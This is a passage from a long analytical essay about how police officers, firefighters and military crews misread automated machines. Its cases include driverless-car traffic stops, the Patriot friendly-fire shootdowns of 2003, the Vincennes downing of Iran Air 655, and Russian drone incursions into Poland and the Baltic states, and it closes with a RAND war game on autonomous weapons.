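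People who misread a machine and then recovered are often the most useful witnesses, but investigators may never hear from them. After landing in Jakarta, the captain of flight 043 reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but not the shaking column or the runaway trim. The duty manager who received the report took it for an everyday technical problem and did not ask for details, and the aircraft took off again the next morning as flight 610. KNKT later judged that flight 043 had met the definition of a serious incident, which would have required an investigation.

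## Police encounters with driverless cars

Many police officers wear cameras, so a recording of a traffic stop can show what an officer thinks a driverless car is doing at that moment. Accident investigators usually have to work out afterwards what people believed about a machine. The company that runs the car can later explain what the car was set to do, although it chooses how much to disclose.

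### Three traffic stops

In April 2022, San Francisco police stopped a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. *Self-driving robotaxi caught on video speeding away from San Francisco police* (Marioni, 2022) describes the footage. An officer walked up to the car, tried a door that would not open, and started back towards his patrol car. The Cruise car then drove across the junction and pulled over again. The police followed, and two officers went to inspect it.

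Marioni wrote that the car "appeared to make a run for it". Cruise said that the car had yielded to the police and then pulled over at "the nearest safe location", as intended. If so, anyone who thought the car was escaping misread its goal. They would also have expected it to keep going, but it stopped on the far side of the junction.

The officer already knew that the car had no driver. He walked away, which showed that he expected it to stay where it was, so he probably also predicted its next action wrongly. Nobody had to jump out of the way, and the uncertainty ended soon afterward when the car stopped again.

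In its statement, Cruise did not explain why the car waited until the officer had left. The car may have stayed still because someone was standing next to it. Or its software, or an employee watching remotely, may have treated the officer's departure as the end of the stop.

The Phoenix case began on 19 June 2024, when an empty Waymo drove into oncoming lanes near some roadworks. Putman reports in *BWC* that, according to police dispatch records, the car also ran a red light and "freaked out". Waymo said that inconsistent construction signs had led the car into the wrong lane, and that it could not get back for about 30 seconds. An officer began the traffic stop during that time. The car then moved forward to clear the junction and pulled into the next car park. The incident took about a minute.

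"Freaked out" could mean that the car seemed to panic or simply that it malfunctioned. The officer was more precise when he told Waymo's representative by phone that there was a construction area and that the car had gone into "opposing lanes of traffic". He had understood what the car did and where the trouble started.

If the officer misread anything, it was probably the car's final movement. He had just pulled in behind a car on the wrong side of the road, and could easily have taken its lurch through the junction for more of the same malfunction. Waymo says the car was getting out of the way, in which case he would have mistaken a deliberate act for a fault. But nothing he is reported to have said shows that he took the movement for a malfunction, and it is unclear whether the red light in the dispatch records relates to this movement or an earlier one. He had up to 30 seconds to watch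 the car before it moved. A driver coming the other way would have had much less time, but IoT World Today's *Phoenix Police Officer Bemused After Pulling Over Driverless Waymo Taxi* (2024) reports that no other vehicle was involved.

Just after midnight on 27 September 2025, two officers were looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, when a driverless Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The car stopped when they switched on their flashing lights. One officer looked inside and said, "Oh, no one's in it." Levenson and Rosenhall, who interviewed the other officer, Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol, for The New York Times, report that the pair used the car's intercom to tell a Waymo representative about the turn and then drove away.

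Officers on a drunk-driving patrol have good reason to suspect that a driver who makes an illegal U-turn is drunk. If these two officers did, they wrongly believed a person was driving until one of them reached the window. Smithmatungol did not say what they had suspected, and either of them may have recognised the Waymo earlier. The mistake would have done no harm, because the car stopped as a sober driver would have and the officers could take as long as they liked to look inside. A guide to recognising automated vehicles, such as the one that grew out of *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), might prevent this kind of error.

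The police called the U-turn a "glitch", according to The Sacramento Bee's *Driverless Car Makes Illegal U-Turn in Front of Calif. Police Officers* (2025). Waymo later said it had taken "immediate steps to address this", which suggests it also considered the turn a mistake. The company did not say whether the car had missed the sign, relied on a faulty map or done something else.

| Stop | How people described the car's behaviour | Company's explanation | Likely misreading | Time available |
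|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2022 | "Make a run for it" (journalist) | Moving to a safer place to stop | Wrong next action | No known deadline |
| Phoenix, 2024 | "Freaked out" (dispatch records) | Misled by signs, then clearing the junction | Possibly a fault seen in a purposeful act | Up to 30 seconds before the car moved on |
| San Bruno, 2025 | "Glitch" (police) | None given for the turn | Possibly the wrong author | Ample once the car had stopped |

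### How these stops became known

All three stops became known because somebody found them odd or funny. The San Francisco video spread on Instagram. A photograph of the Phoenix stop appeared on Reddit, and the attention led Waymo to issue a statement. The San Bruno police announced their stop with a joke that their citation books had no box for "robot". If a driverless car pulls over and everyone leaves after a short phone call, nobody has much reason to post about it. The three cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often officers misread driverless cars. A phrase such as "freaked out" may also have been a joke.

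Companies have an interest in describing their cars' behaviour as intended. In *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), a report by the Police Executive Research Forum, Lieutenant William White of the Austin police describes an incident in which Waymo checked its own video and said the car "operated within their parameters". White then found footage from an officer's body camera and concluded that, if those were the parameters, the car was breaking the law.

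A driverless car can do exactly what its software set it to do and still break the law. A company's statement that a car behaved "as intended" may therefore be accurate about the machine's intention without showing that a police officer was wrong to object.

### Habits learned from human drivers

Years of stopping human drivers teach officers that a car which moves off before the stop is over is probably fleeing. Some invented numbers show why this is a sensible belief about people. Suppose that 2 in 100 stopped drivers mean to flee and all of them drive off, while only 1 in 500 of the others drives off through a misunderstanding. Once a car has driven off, the odds that it is fleeing are

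$$\frac{2}{98}\times\frac{1}{1/500}\approx 10.2$$

to 1, or about 91 per cent.

When a driverless car moves during a police stop, the chance that it is trying to escape is close to zero unless somebody has seized control of it, because the software can't be arrested. It is more likely that the car is moving to a safer place to stop, that its software has treated the stop as finished, or that something has gone wrong. An officer who doesn't think of these possibilities will see flight as the best explanation.

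Officers also expect drivers to respond to gestures and shouts. According to an article in Police Chief Magazine, an officer directing traffic round a motorway crash normally relies on hand gestures and eye contact with the driver. Eye contact lets the officer confirm that the driver has seen the gesture. With an empty car, the officer loses that confirmation, even if the software recognises the gesture.

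Officers who judge a driverless car's intentions from its movement can be misled. Nicole Jones, a deputy chief in San Francisco, told PERF that motorcycle officers escorting motorcades had stopped Waymos at junctions, but a car had then driven round the motorcycle and into the motorcade's lane. A human driver who stops for a police officer has nearly always understood the order and will wait, but a driverless car may stop only because a motorcycle is in its way. Both cars look the same while stationary, so the officer can infer almost nothing from the stop about whether the car will stay. Similarly, the drivers on the test track could not tell from a rubbish bag whether their car would brake.

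The officer may then have very little time. If a stationary car five metres away starts towards him and accelerates by 2 metres per second every second, it will reach him in

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 5}{2}}\approx 2.2\text{ seconds}$$

If he needs one second to step aside, he has 1.2 seconds to realise that the car is not waiting for him. In practice the car would probably steer round him, as Jones described, and the motorcade would be in greater danger.

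Human drivers also remember instructions. If an officer holds up a hand and a lorry then passes between them, the driver knows the order still stands. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars partly because of a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the problem as cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two accounts suggest that the car obeyed the signal only while the officer was in view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

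An officer in that position may have had good evidence that the car understood him, because it had just done as he asked. His judgment of the car's intention would have been correct at that moment but no longer correct a few seconds later.

Some officers seem to have replaced one wrong expectation of driverless cars with another, that the cars will be too cautious, and an officer who expects this will be slow to move out of the way. Lisa Davis, Austin's police chief, told PERF that people might think the cars would be very cautious and stop at once, but that they will drive through a yellow light if the junction is clear. White said that Cruise's cars used to keep approaching motorcycle officers who were directing traffic, until the officers feared for their safety.

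### Closed roads and emergency scenes

Several incidents in 2026 involved people who may not have been watching the car at all. On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco so that debris could be cleared, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which a Waymo edges towards an opening beside the patrol cars and pauses. The officers close the gap, and the car drops back into the queue.

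These officers apparently understood that the car was looking for a way past, and its slow approach gave them enough time to recognise this and block it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a traffic break after moving to California, but slowing down anyway because police cars with flashing lights were swerving across the road ahead. Human drivers can usually infer what the police want even if they have never seen the manoeuvre.

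Hogan points out that a driverless car that gets past the police could reach workers who are clearing debris and think the road is closed. They would not be expecting a car, so they could start reacting only once they noticed it. They may also have their backs to the traffic, since closing the road is meant to let them work without watching for cars.

The same expectation protects people at other closed scenes.

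- Waymo recorded eight incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. It reported no collisions or injuries.
- On 20 June 2026 a car run by Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, apparently drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, according to Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*. Zoox recalled its whole fleet.
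- In November 2026 a Waymo drove through police tape at a crash investigation in Phoenix, as a local news site reported in The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026).

Police tape stops cars only because drivers know what it means, and officers behind it rely on that knowledge without thinking about it. Smoke is worse in one respect, because it can hide the car and the firefighters from each other.

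In *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, Moon (2026) reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that manufacturers solve the problem. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require companies to hold a licence and have emergency response plans.

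These reports don't establish how often people at the scenes misread a car, because they describe what the cars did and include little about what anyone expected. The 11 closed-lane incidents came from a fleet of 4,488 vehicles, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly. In 2025, before the incidents listed here, PERF's police officials said they had not found driverless cars more dangerous to the public than human drivers.

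### Officers who understood the car but could not direct it

Many encounters went badly even though the officer had a fairly accurate idea of what the car would do. In February 2023 a driverless car approached a large fire near Golden Gate Park in San Francisco. *San Francisco's police, fire departments fret about push for more self-driving cars* (Kerr, 2023) includes police body camera audio in which someone tells the car, "No, go back," and then decides to light a flare to keep the car from running over the water line.

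The speaker first addressed the car as if it had a driver who could hear, but almost at once began looking for something the car might detect as an obstacle. In Dennett's terms, he moved from the intentional stance towards the design stance. He seems to have understood the danger that the car would drive over a hose it did not recognise as important, but he had no reliable way to stop it.

Austin firefighters had a similar problem in September 2023, when five Cruise cars got stuck in a junction closed because of crowds leaving an amphitheatre. Fire officials wrote that the people and traffic had "confused" the cars, according to Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023). After a call to the company, the responders were able to steer the cars out by hand, which they noted worked but was not fast.

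Calling the cars "confused" describes them in mental terms, but in this case it led people to predict correctly that the cars would stay where they were until somebody moved them. White similarly says that driverless cars "freeze until they figure out what's going on".

The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) counts about 50 written fire department reports of interference that year and sorts them into five kinds. Two involved stopped cars that blocked the way, either to an emergency or in and out of a fire station. The other three involved moving cars: contact or near misses with people or equipment, intrusion into a fire scene, and unpredictable driving nearby. Firefighters have to predict a car's next move under pressure only in these last three kinds, and a crew stuck behind a stopped car may understand it perfectly well.

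The officers in Phoenix and San Bruno also knew what had gone wrong but did not write a ticket. San Bruno police could not, because California's law allowing police to issue notices of noncompliance did not take effect until July 2026. The Phoenix dispatch records contain the note "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER", although Levenson and Rosenhall report that Arizona, unlike California, has a law that lets police cite driverless vehicles. In both cities, the question of a ticket arose only after the danger had passed.

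### What surveys of first responders have measured

Interviews with first responders suggest that they care more about controlling a driverless car than about working out what it intends to do. *In Pursuit of Emergency Procedures for Automated Driving System-Involved Scenarios* (Terry, Trimble and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 79 police, fire and ambulance officials in the United States and Canada about six situations, including traffic stops and directing traffic. Most of their answers concerned how to disable the vehicle. This is sensible, because someone who can switch a car off no longer needs to predict what it will do. The pilots of Lion Air flight 043 similarly regained control of their plane by cutting off the trim motor without knowing what was making it run.

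Few first responders have been trained to deal with driverless cars. In a July 2022 survey of 1,049 first responders across the United States, 82 per cent had received no safety training on automated or connected vehicles (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Do first responders trust connected and automated vehicles (CAVs)?*). In a survey of 378 people reached through a police chiefs' association, only five had received guidance from their agency on self-driving vehicles, and only 27 knew of any operating in their area (Trimble, Baker and colleagues, 2025, *Public Safety Considerations for Automated Driving System (ADS) Deployment*).

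Training may become harder to keep up as more companies start services. Jones told PERF that her officers would not remember 50 companies' training videos, and that each company has its own way of letting an officer take over a car. White said that companies readily offer training but that his department is too short-staffed to send many people.

When Liu and colleagues asked why people distrusted driverless cars, 45 per cent said the cars were unpredictable. Most respondents had probably never encountered one at work, so their answers may not be direct evidence of misreading. Forty-three per cent also said they had no trust in human drivers passing an incident scene. People from fire departments made up 43 per cent of the sample and people who had worked only in law enforcement made up 6 per cent, so the survey provides little evidence about police.

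An officer who thinks driverless cars are unpredictable may be safer around them than one who is confident. She will keep her distance and watch for the car to move, whereas an officer who is sure that a raised hand will keep it stopped may turn his back. A survey of attitudes can't show which officer would predict a particular car's behaviour more accurately.

Recent research still focuses on attitudes. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, on their views of autonomous ambulances and whom they would hold responsible for a crash. Researchers could measure misreading by asking officers for predictions, as Sarter and Woods did with pilots. They could show officers body-camera footage that stops before the car acts, ask what it will do next, and compare the answers with the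 car's records of what it was set to do. The footage could include uneventful encounters as well as famous ones.

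## Military inquiries and drone incidents

A police officer who can't make sense of a driverless car can phone the company that runs it, but soldiers rarely have that option. Some have misread their own automated weapons, despite having trained on them, when they had only minutes or seconds to interpret them. Others have had to work out what an opponent's drone was set to do from little more than a radar track.

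### Patriot's two modes

The best-known cases of crews misreading their own weapon involve Patriot, a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died.

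Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led its study of the shootdowns. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who does nothing permits a launch.

Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more aircraft could be mistaken for missiles, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an interception.

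### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado jet began descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They checked for a friendly transponder reply, received none and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

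According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode. It is therefore unclear whether the crew gave an order to fire or let the system fire automatically. Either way, they intended it to fire and correctly expected that it would, but they misunderstood what its symbol meant.

The symbol meant only that the track fitted a list of criteria, such as its flight profile and the lack of a transponder reply. The list covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought it far too broad for the threat from Iraq. A descending Tornado whose transponder had failed met the criteria. The transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning.

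The crew's transponder check gave them little new information, because the missing reply was already one of the reasons for the symbol. They could have learned more from a second, unencrypted transponder code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded it. Battalion headquarters also had a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

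The board concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the target had been an anti-radiation missile, as the symbol indicated, waiting could have killed them. In hindsight that risk looks small, because all nine real missiles that US Patriot units engaged in the war were ballistic, and the only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. The crew could not have known this in the first days of the invasion.

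US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributing factors, along with Patriot's classification criteria and the crew's training.

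A system can make very few mistakes and still be wrong about many of the targets it engages. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights, but these were 18 per cent of its engagements. A crew that hears only the rate per flight has little reason to doubt a symbol on the screen, while knowing the share of engagements would give them a reason to check it again.

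### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired, so units left it in automatic mode but put launchers on standby. On 2 April 2003 Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley writes that this was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference.

The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare to fire and gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher could fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

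On this account, the director assumed the wrong mode because he or she either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic. The new precaution made this mistake easier, because putting a launcher on "ready" sounds like a preparatory step but now also removed the last barrier to firing.

In the official summary, by contrast, Central Command's investigators wrote that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports. If so, the staff meant to fire and were mistaken about the target, not the mode. A news story in the AI Incident Database adds that the command centre had designated the jet's path as a missile track, whereas Hawley says the jet was simply in the wrong place when the interceptor began searching for a target.

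Hawley's version is more detailed, and his team read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people at Patriot's home base, but he published it 14 years after the event. Even if he is right about the order, the staff might have decided to fire a few seconds later anyway, because they believed a missile was coming. They probably had little time to reconsider. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a Patriot unit to get the Air Force's permission to engage.

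The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interception after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this information was never included in training. According to an Army briefing described in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had deteriorated.

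The Army has since included similar incidents in its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people struggle to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the work. He argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board (*Reconstructing Combat Decisions*). The intentions at issue were those of the airliner's human crew. The case contrasts with Patriot because the ship's combat system, Aegis, held accurate data that contradicted what the sailors believed.

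Before the airliner appeared, the crew of the Vincennes already had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, US intelligence had warned of an unusual assault that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport from which the flight took off. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that the captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

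Two mistakes strengthened the crew's expectation. Soon after take-off, an operator picked up a military transponder code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. He had set his equipment to listen to the area around the airport and had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner, so the code may have come from another aircraft. Later, sailors reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first of these reports, the captain decided to fire.

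The investigators never explained the altitude mistake. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, attributes it to a change of track number. The crew knew the airliner as track 4474. The computer then matched that track to another ship's track, number 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he received a correct answer about the jet instead of the airliner. *The Vincennes Incident*, a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, treats such a mix-up as one possible explanation.

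If Cox is right, the captain misread his own system as well as the airliner. His mistake resembled a mode error, because the same four digits now produced a different answer and nothing had alerted him to the change.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, although his ship had less advanced equipment. He saw that it was climbing steadily and emitting no radar signals typical of an F-14. He then pointed his missile radar at it, which would probably have provoked a reaction from a fighter, but the aircraft did not react. He did not tell the crew of the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave them a better picture than he had.

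Crowe thought the crew's mistakes had probably made no difference, because an unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and kept approaching would have looked dangerous anyway. That is possible, but Crowe was defending the Navy's conduct, and Cox notes that Crowe had wrongly told the press that the Vincennes was in international waters. Carlson's judgement shows that a captain could reach the right conclusion from the available evidence, although Carlson was apparently not in the gun battle.

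Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado, and the crew accepted the classification. Aegis does not identify types of aircraft, so the sailors labeled the airliner an F-14 themselves and then overlooked altitude readings that should have made them doubt the label. Advice to trust automation less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner. Crowe recommended a display showing whether an aircraft is ascending or descending.

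The case fits the Bayesian account but provides little evidence for or against the proposed intentionality bias, because a scheduled flight to Dubai is as purposeful as an attack.

### Nineteen crossings into Poland

Drones violated Polish airspace 19 times during a Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025, according to the Polish prime minister, cited in the BBC's *Accidental or deliberate?*. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three drones. The Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* identifies the debris as Russian, probably from Gerberas, drones that can carry explosives or serve as decoys. Polish authorities recovered the remains of 17 drones and found that none were armed, according to Brussels Signal's *Poland rebuffs Trump suggestion that Russian drone incursion a possible accident* (2025).

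A drone that follows a programmed route can enter Poland because someone planned the route that way or because its navigation failed. Such a failure can result from jamming, which cuts the drone off from satellite navigation, or spoofing, which feeds it a false position. A diverted drone may still be set to fly to a target in Ukraine, in which case anyone who thinks it is attacking Poland has misread its intention.

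The pilots who shot the drones down did not have to decide whether they had been sent deliberately, because even a stray drone can hit a house. Firing was also risky. Falling debris, probably from a NATO interceptor, damaged a house near Lublin.

Polish officials argued that the incursion was deliberate. Marcin Bosacki, a deputy foreign minister, told the UN Security Council that 19 violations over seven hours could not be an accident (Sydorenko, 2025). Earlier incidents had involved only one or two drones, according to FIIA's *Russia's drone incursions* (2025). Researchers at InformNapalm, a group that analyses public evidence, noted that the flight paths closely followed those of earlier violations and concluded that Russia had set the route on purpose, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia programmed drones along previously used violation routes*. Experts told AP that a deliberate act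 was highly possible, partly because a jammed drone would normally land or turn back.

Others thought the drones might have strayed. Belarus's military chief, Pavel Muraveiko, blamed jamming by both Russia and Ukraine. Poland's chief of staff said Belarus had warned his forces that drones were approaching, which would be odd for a close Russian ally that knew of a planned incursion. Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors* notes that Gerberas lack the anti-jamming antennas of more expensive Russian drones and often veer far off course, though never before on this scale. The Spectator's *Why is Putin probing Poland with drones?* (2025) cites unconfirmed reports that some Russian bombers turned back after the drones entered Poland, as if their commanders wanted to avoid escalation. Donald Trump also suggested the incursion could have been a mistake.

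Russia denied planning any strikes on Poland and said that nobody had shown the drones were Russian, according to Clingendael (2025), a Dutch research institute. Russian officials did not blame a navigation error, but they did imply that the drones could not fly that far, which is hard to reconcile with the debris.

The number of drones is weaker evidence than Bosacki suggested, because one jammer, or one error in the data loaded into every drone, could divert many of them at once. The number does practically rule out 19 separate faults. If Russia launched 400 drones in a night and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of straying into Poland, four would stray on an average night, and 19 or more would do so about once in 25 million nights. The familiar routes are also ambiguous, since Russia may have reused a flight plan or the drones may have kept meeting the same interference.

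The drones being unarmed doesn't establish Russia's intent either. Russia might send unarmed drones to test NATO without killing anyone, but it also uses Gerberas as decoys in ordinary attacks on Ukraine.

General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's commander in Europe, said soon afterwards that he did not yet know whether the incursion was intentional. More than a week after the incursion, Western intelligence agencies had not reached a conclusion and NATO had no consensus, according to a CNN report relayed in Adnkronos' *Poland, US and other allied intelligence uncertain* (2025). A radar operator with only minutes to decide could hardly have determined intent when specialists with wreckage and radar records had not done so in a week.

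### Drones over NATO countries in 2026

In September 2026 an armed drone flew into Lithuania, apparently by accident. The military detected it around midnight on 15 September, and Italian jets shot it down about 20 minutes later, as Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026) reports. It was the first drone destroyed over the country. The military said it would "not rush to conclusions".

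Others were quicker to interpret the incident. Later that day, *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe* (Nerozzi, 2026) presented the drone as part of a growing campaign of Russian hybrid attacks, meaning hostile acts short of open war. The following day, President Gitanas Nausėda gave a different preliminary assessment. He said the drone was a Gerbera on its way to attack Ukraine until Ukrainian jamming or spoofing diverted it (Meduza, *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course*, 2026).

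Lithuania had no obvious reason to excuse Russia, which makes Nausėda's assessment more credible. If he is right, the explosives showed that the drone was set to attack something, but not that its target was Lithuania. The unarmed drones over Poland, by contrast, may have been sent there deliberately. A drone's payload is a good indication of how dangerous it is, but not a reliable sign of where its operators meant it to go.

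The same question arose in Poland on 23 November 2026, when a drone crossed the border from Ukraine at 10.50 p.m., flew about 20 kilometres into the country, turned round before reaching the city of Chełm and left after eight or nine minutes. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosyjski dron latał nad Polską 9 minut. Dlaczego wojsko go nie zestrzeliło?* (2026) reports that the military used its speed to identify it as a Russian jet-powered drone.

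Paweł Zalewski, a deputy defence minister, said it was hard to imagine that the incursion was accidental, though he did not know whether the drone was armed or on reconnaissance. Unnamed sources quoted in Nasz Dziennik's *W polską przestrzeń na kilka minut wleciał rosyjski dron* (2026) said it carried cameras and was probably on reconnaissance. A military spokesman did not confirm this.

One would expect a loop like this from a reconnaissance flight, but it also fits an accident, since experts who spoke to AP in 2025 expected a jammed drone to land or turn back. Officials may have been readier to see hostile intent because three Russian cruise missiles had entered Poland three days earlier.

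The operational commander authorised ground-based weapons to shoot the drone down. Rzeczpospolita reports that the drone left before they fired and that bad weather had kept Polish aircraft away from the border. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian drone breaches Polish airspace during attack on Ukraine* (2026) instead attributes the decision not to fire to concern for civilians. The commander had under nine minutes to act but did not need to know the drone's purpose. Zalewski said that Poland treats everything that flies into its airspace as a threat that may be armed. Under this policy, crews don't have to judge a drone's purpose, which they can't do reliably, but they will sometimes shoot at drones that have strayed off course.

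It can even be unclear who owns a drone. On 1 September 2026, Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia. Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* that jets took off to meet one heading for the Estonian city of Narva, but it turned back towards Russia before reaching the border. Half an hour later, another drone crossed into southeastern Estonia.

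On 27 November Latvia launched an interceptor drone at an intruder. The interceptor came back without establishing where the intruder was from, according to *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026). A Russian drone and a Ukrainian one can look alike on radar, but governments would respond to them very differently.

### Soldiers under a drone

A soldier at the front in Ukraine who sees a small drone overhead may have to judge whether it is searching, about to attack or waiting for him to surrender. Radar inquiries reveal little about that judgement, which depends partly on who or what is controlling the drone. Raising his hands may change what the drone does next if a remote operator is watching through its camera, but may do nothing if software is steering it towards a target. The soldier may be unable to tell which is in control.

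A soldier who pleads with a drone may be addressing the person he imagines behind the camera rather than the machine. An interviewer would have to ask whom he thought he was addressing before counting his plea as a case of the intentional stance towards a machine. Interviews would also miss many of the worst misreadings, because soldiers who wrongly believed that a drone had accepted their surrender may not have survived. Published videos are also a selective sample, because armies choose which recordings to release.

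### Missing records

The Army's inquiry reports on the Patriot shootdowns and the full Defense Science Board report are classified. Publishing them might show which mode the Tornado crew were in and what the tactical director meant by "ready". It might not resolve everything, because the Board found there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Secrecy can also affect how people see a crew's decision. The Navy at first withheld the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, and this omission made the gunboats' behaviour look more aggressive.

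The most useful evidence about the drones over Poland would be each drone's programmed route and a log of the positions its navigation system calculated. Together, these could show whether a drone flew its programmed route or went off course. President Karol Nawrocki said that all the material available to Poland's leaders pointed to a deliberate act, but outsiders cannot check this while the material stays secret. Even a complete log would not show who in Russia approved the route or why.

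False stories spread quickly in the meantime. EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace* reports that pro-Kremlin accounts called the incursion into Poland a Ukrainian false-flag operation. In Lithuania, some people claimed that the September shootdown was a training exercise or a publicity stunt. Daily Baltic's *Skeptics spread false claims after Lithuania drone incident* (2026) notes that police and soldiers had kept journalists away from the site, and that a flock of birds had set off an alert two days earlier.

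Near misses leave even less evidence. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 that Patriot's automatic mode misclassified friendly aircraft and almost led crews to shoot them down. Good records of those incidents would show how crews caught the mistake and how long it took.

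## War games and survey experiments on machines in a crisis

War games can supply some of the evidence that military inquiries lack, because the organisers know what each side has set its machines to do and can ask the other side straight away what it thinks is happening. They also let researchers study crises that have not happened yet, such as a clash between two forces that both rely heavily on autonomous weapons.

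### A blockade by one ship

The American research organisation RAND staged a clash of that kind for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the harm it would suffer from an action outweighs the benefit, so the opponent has to understand the threat. In the game, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had autonomous weapons and some crewed ships and submarines.

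A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the main moves:

1. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much.
2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to work fully autonomously. China only watched.
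3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The US players were bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
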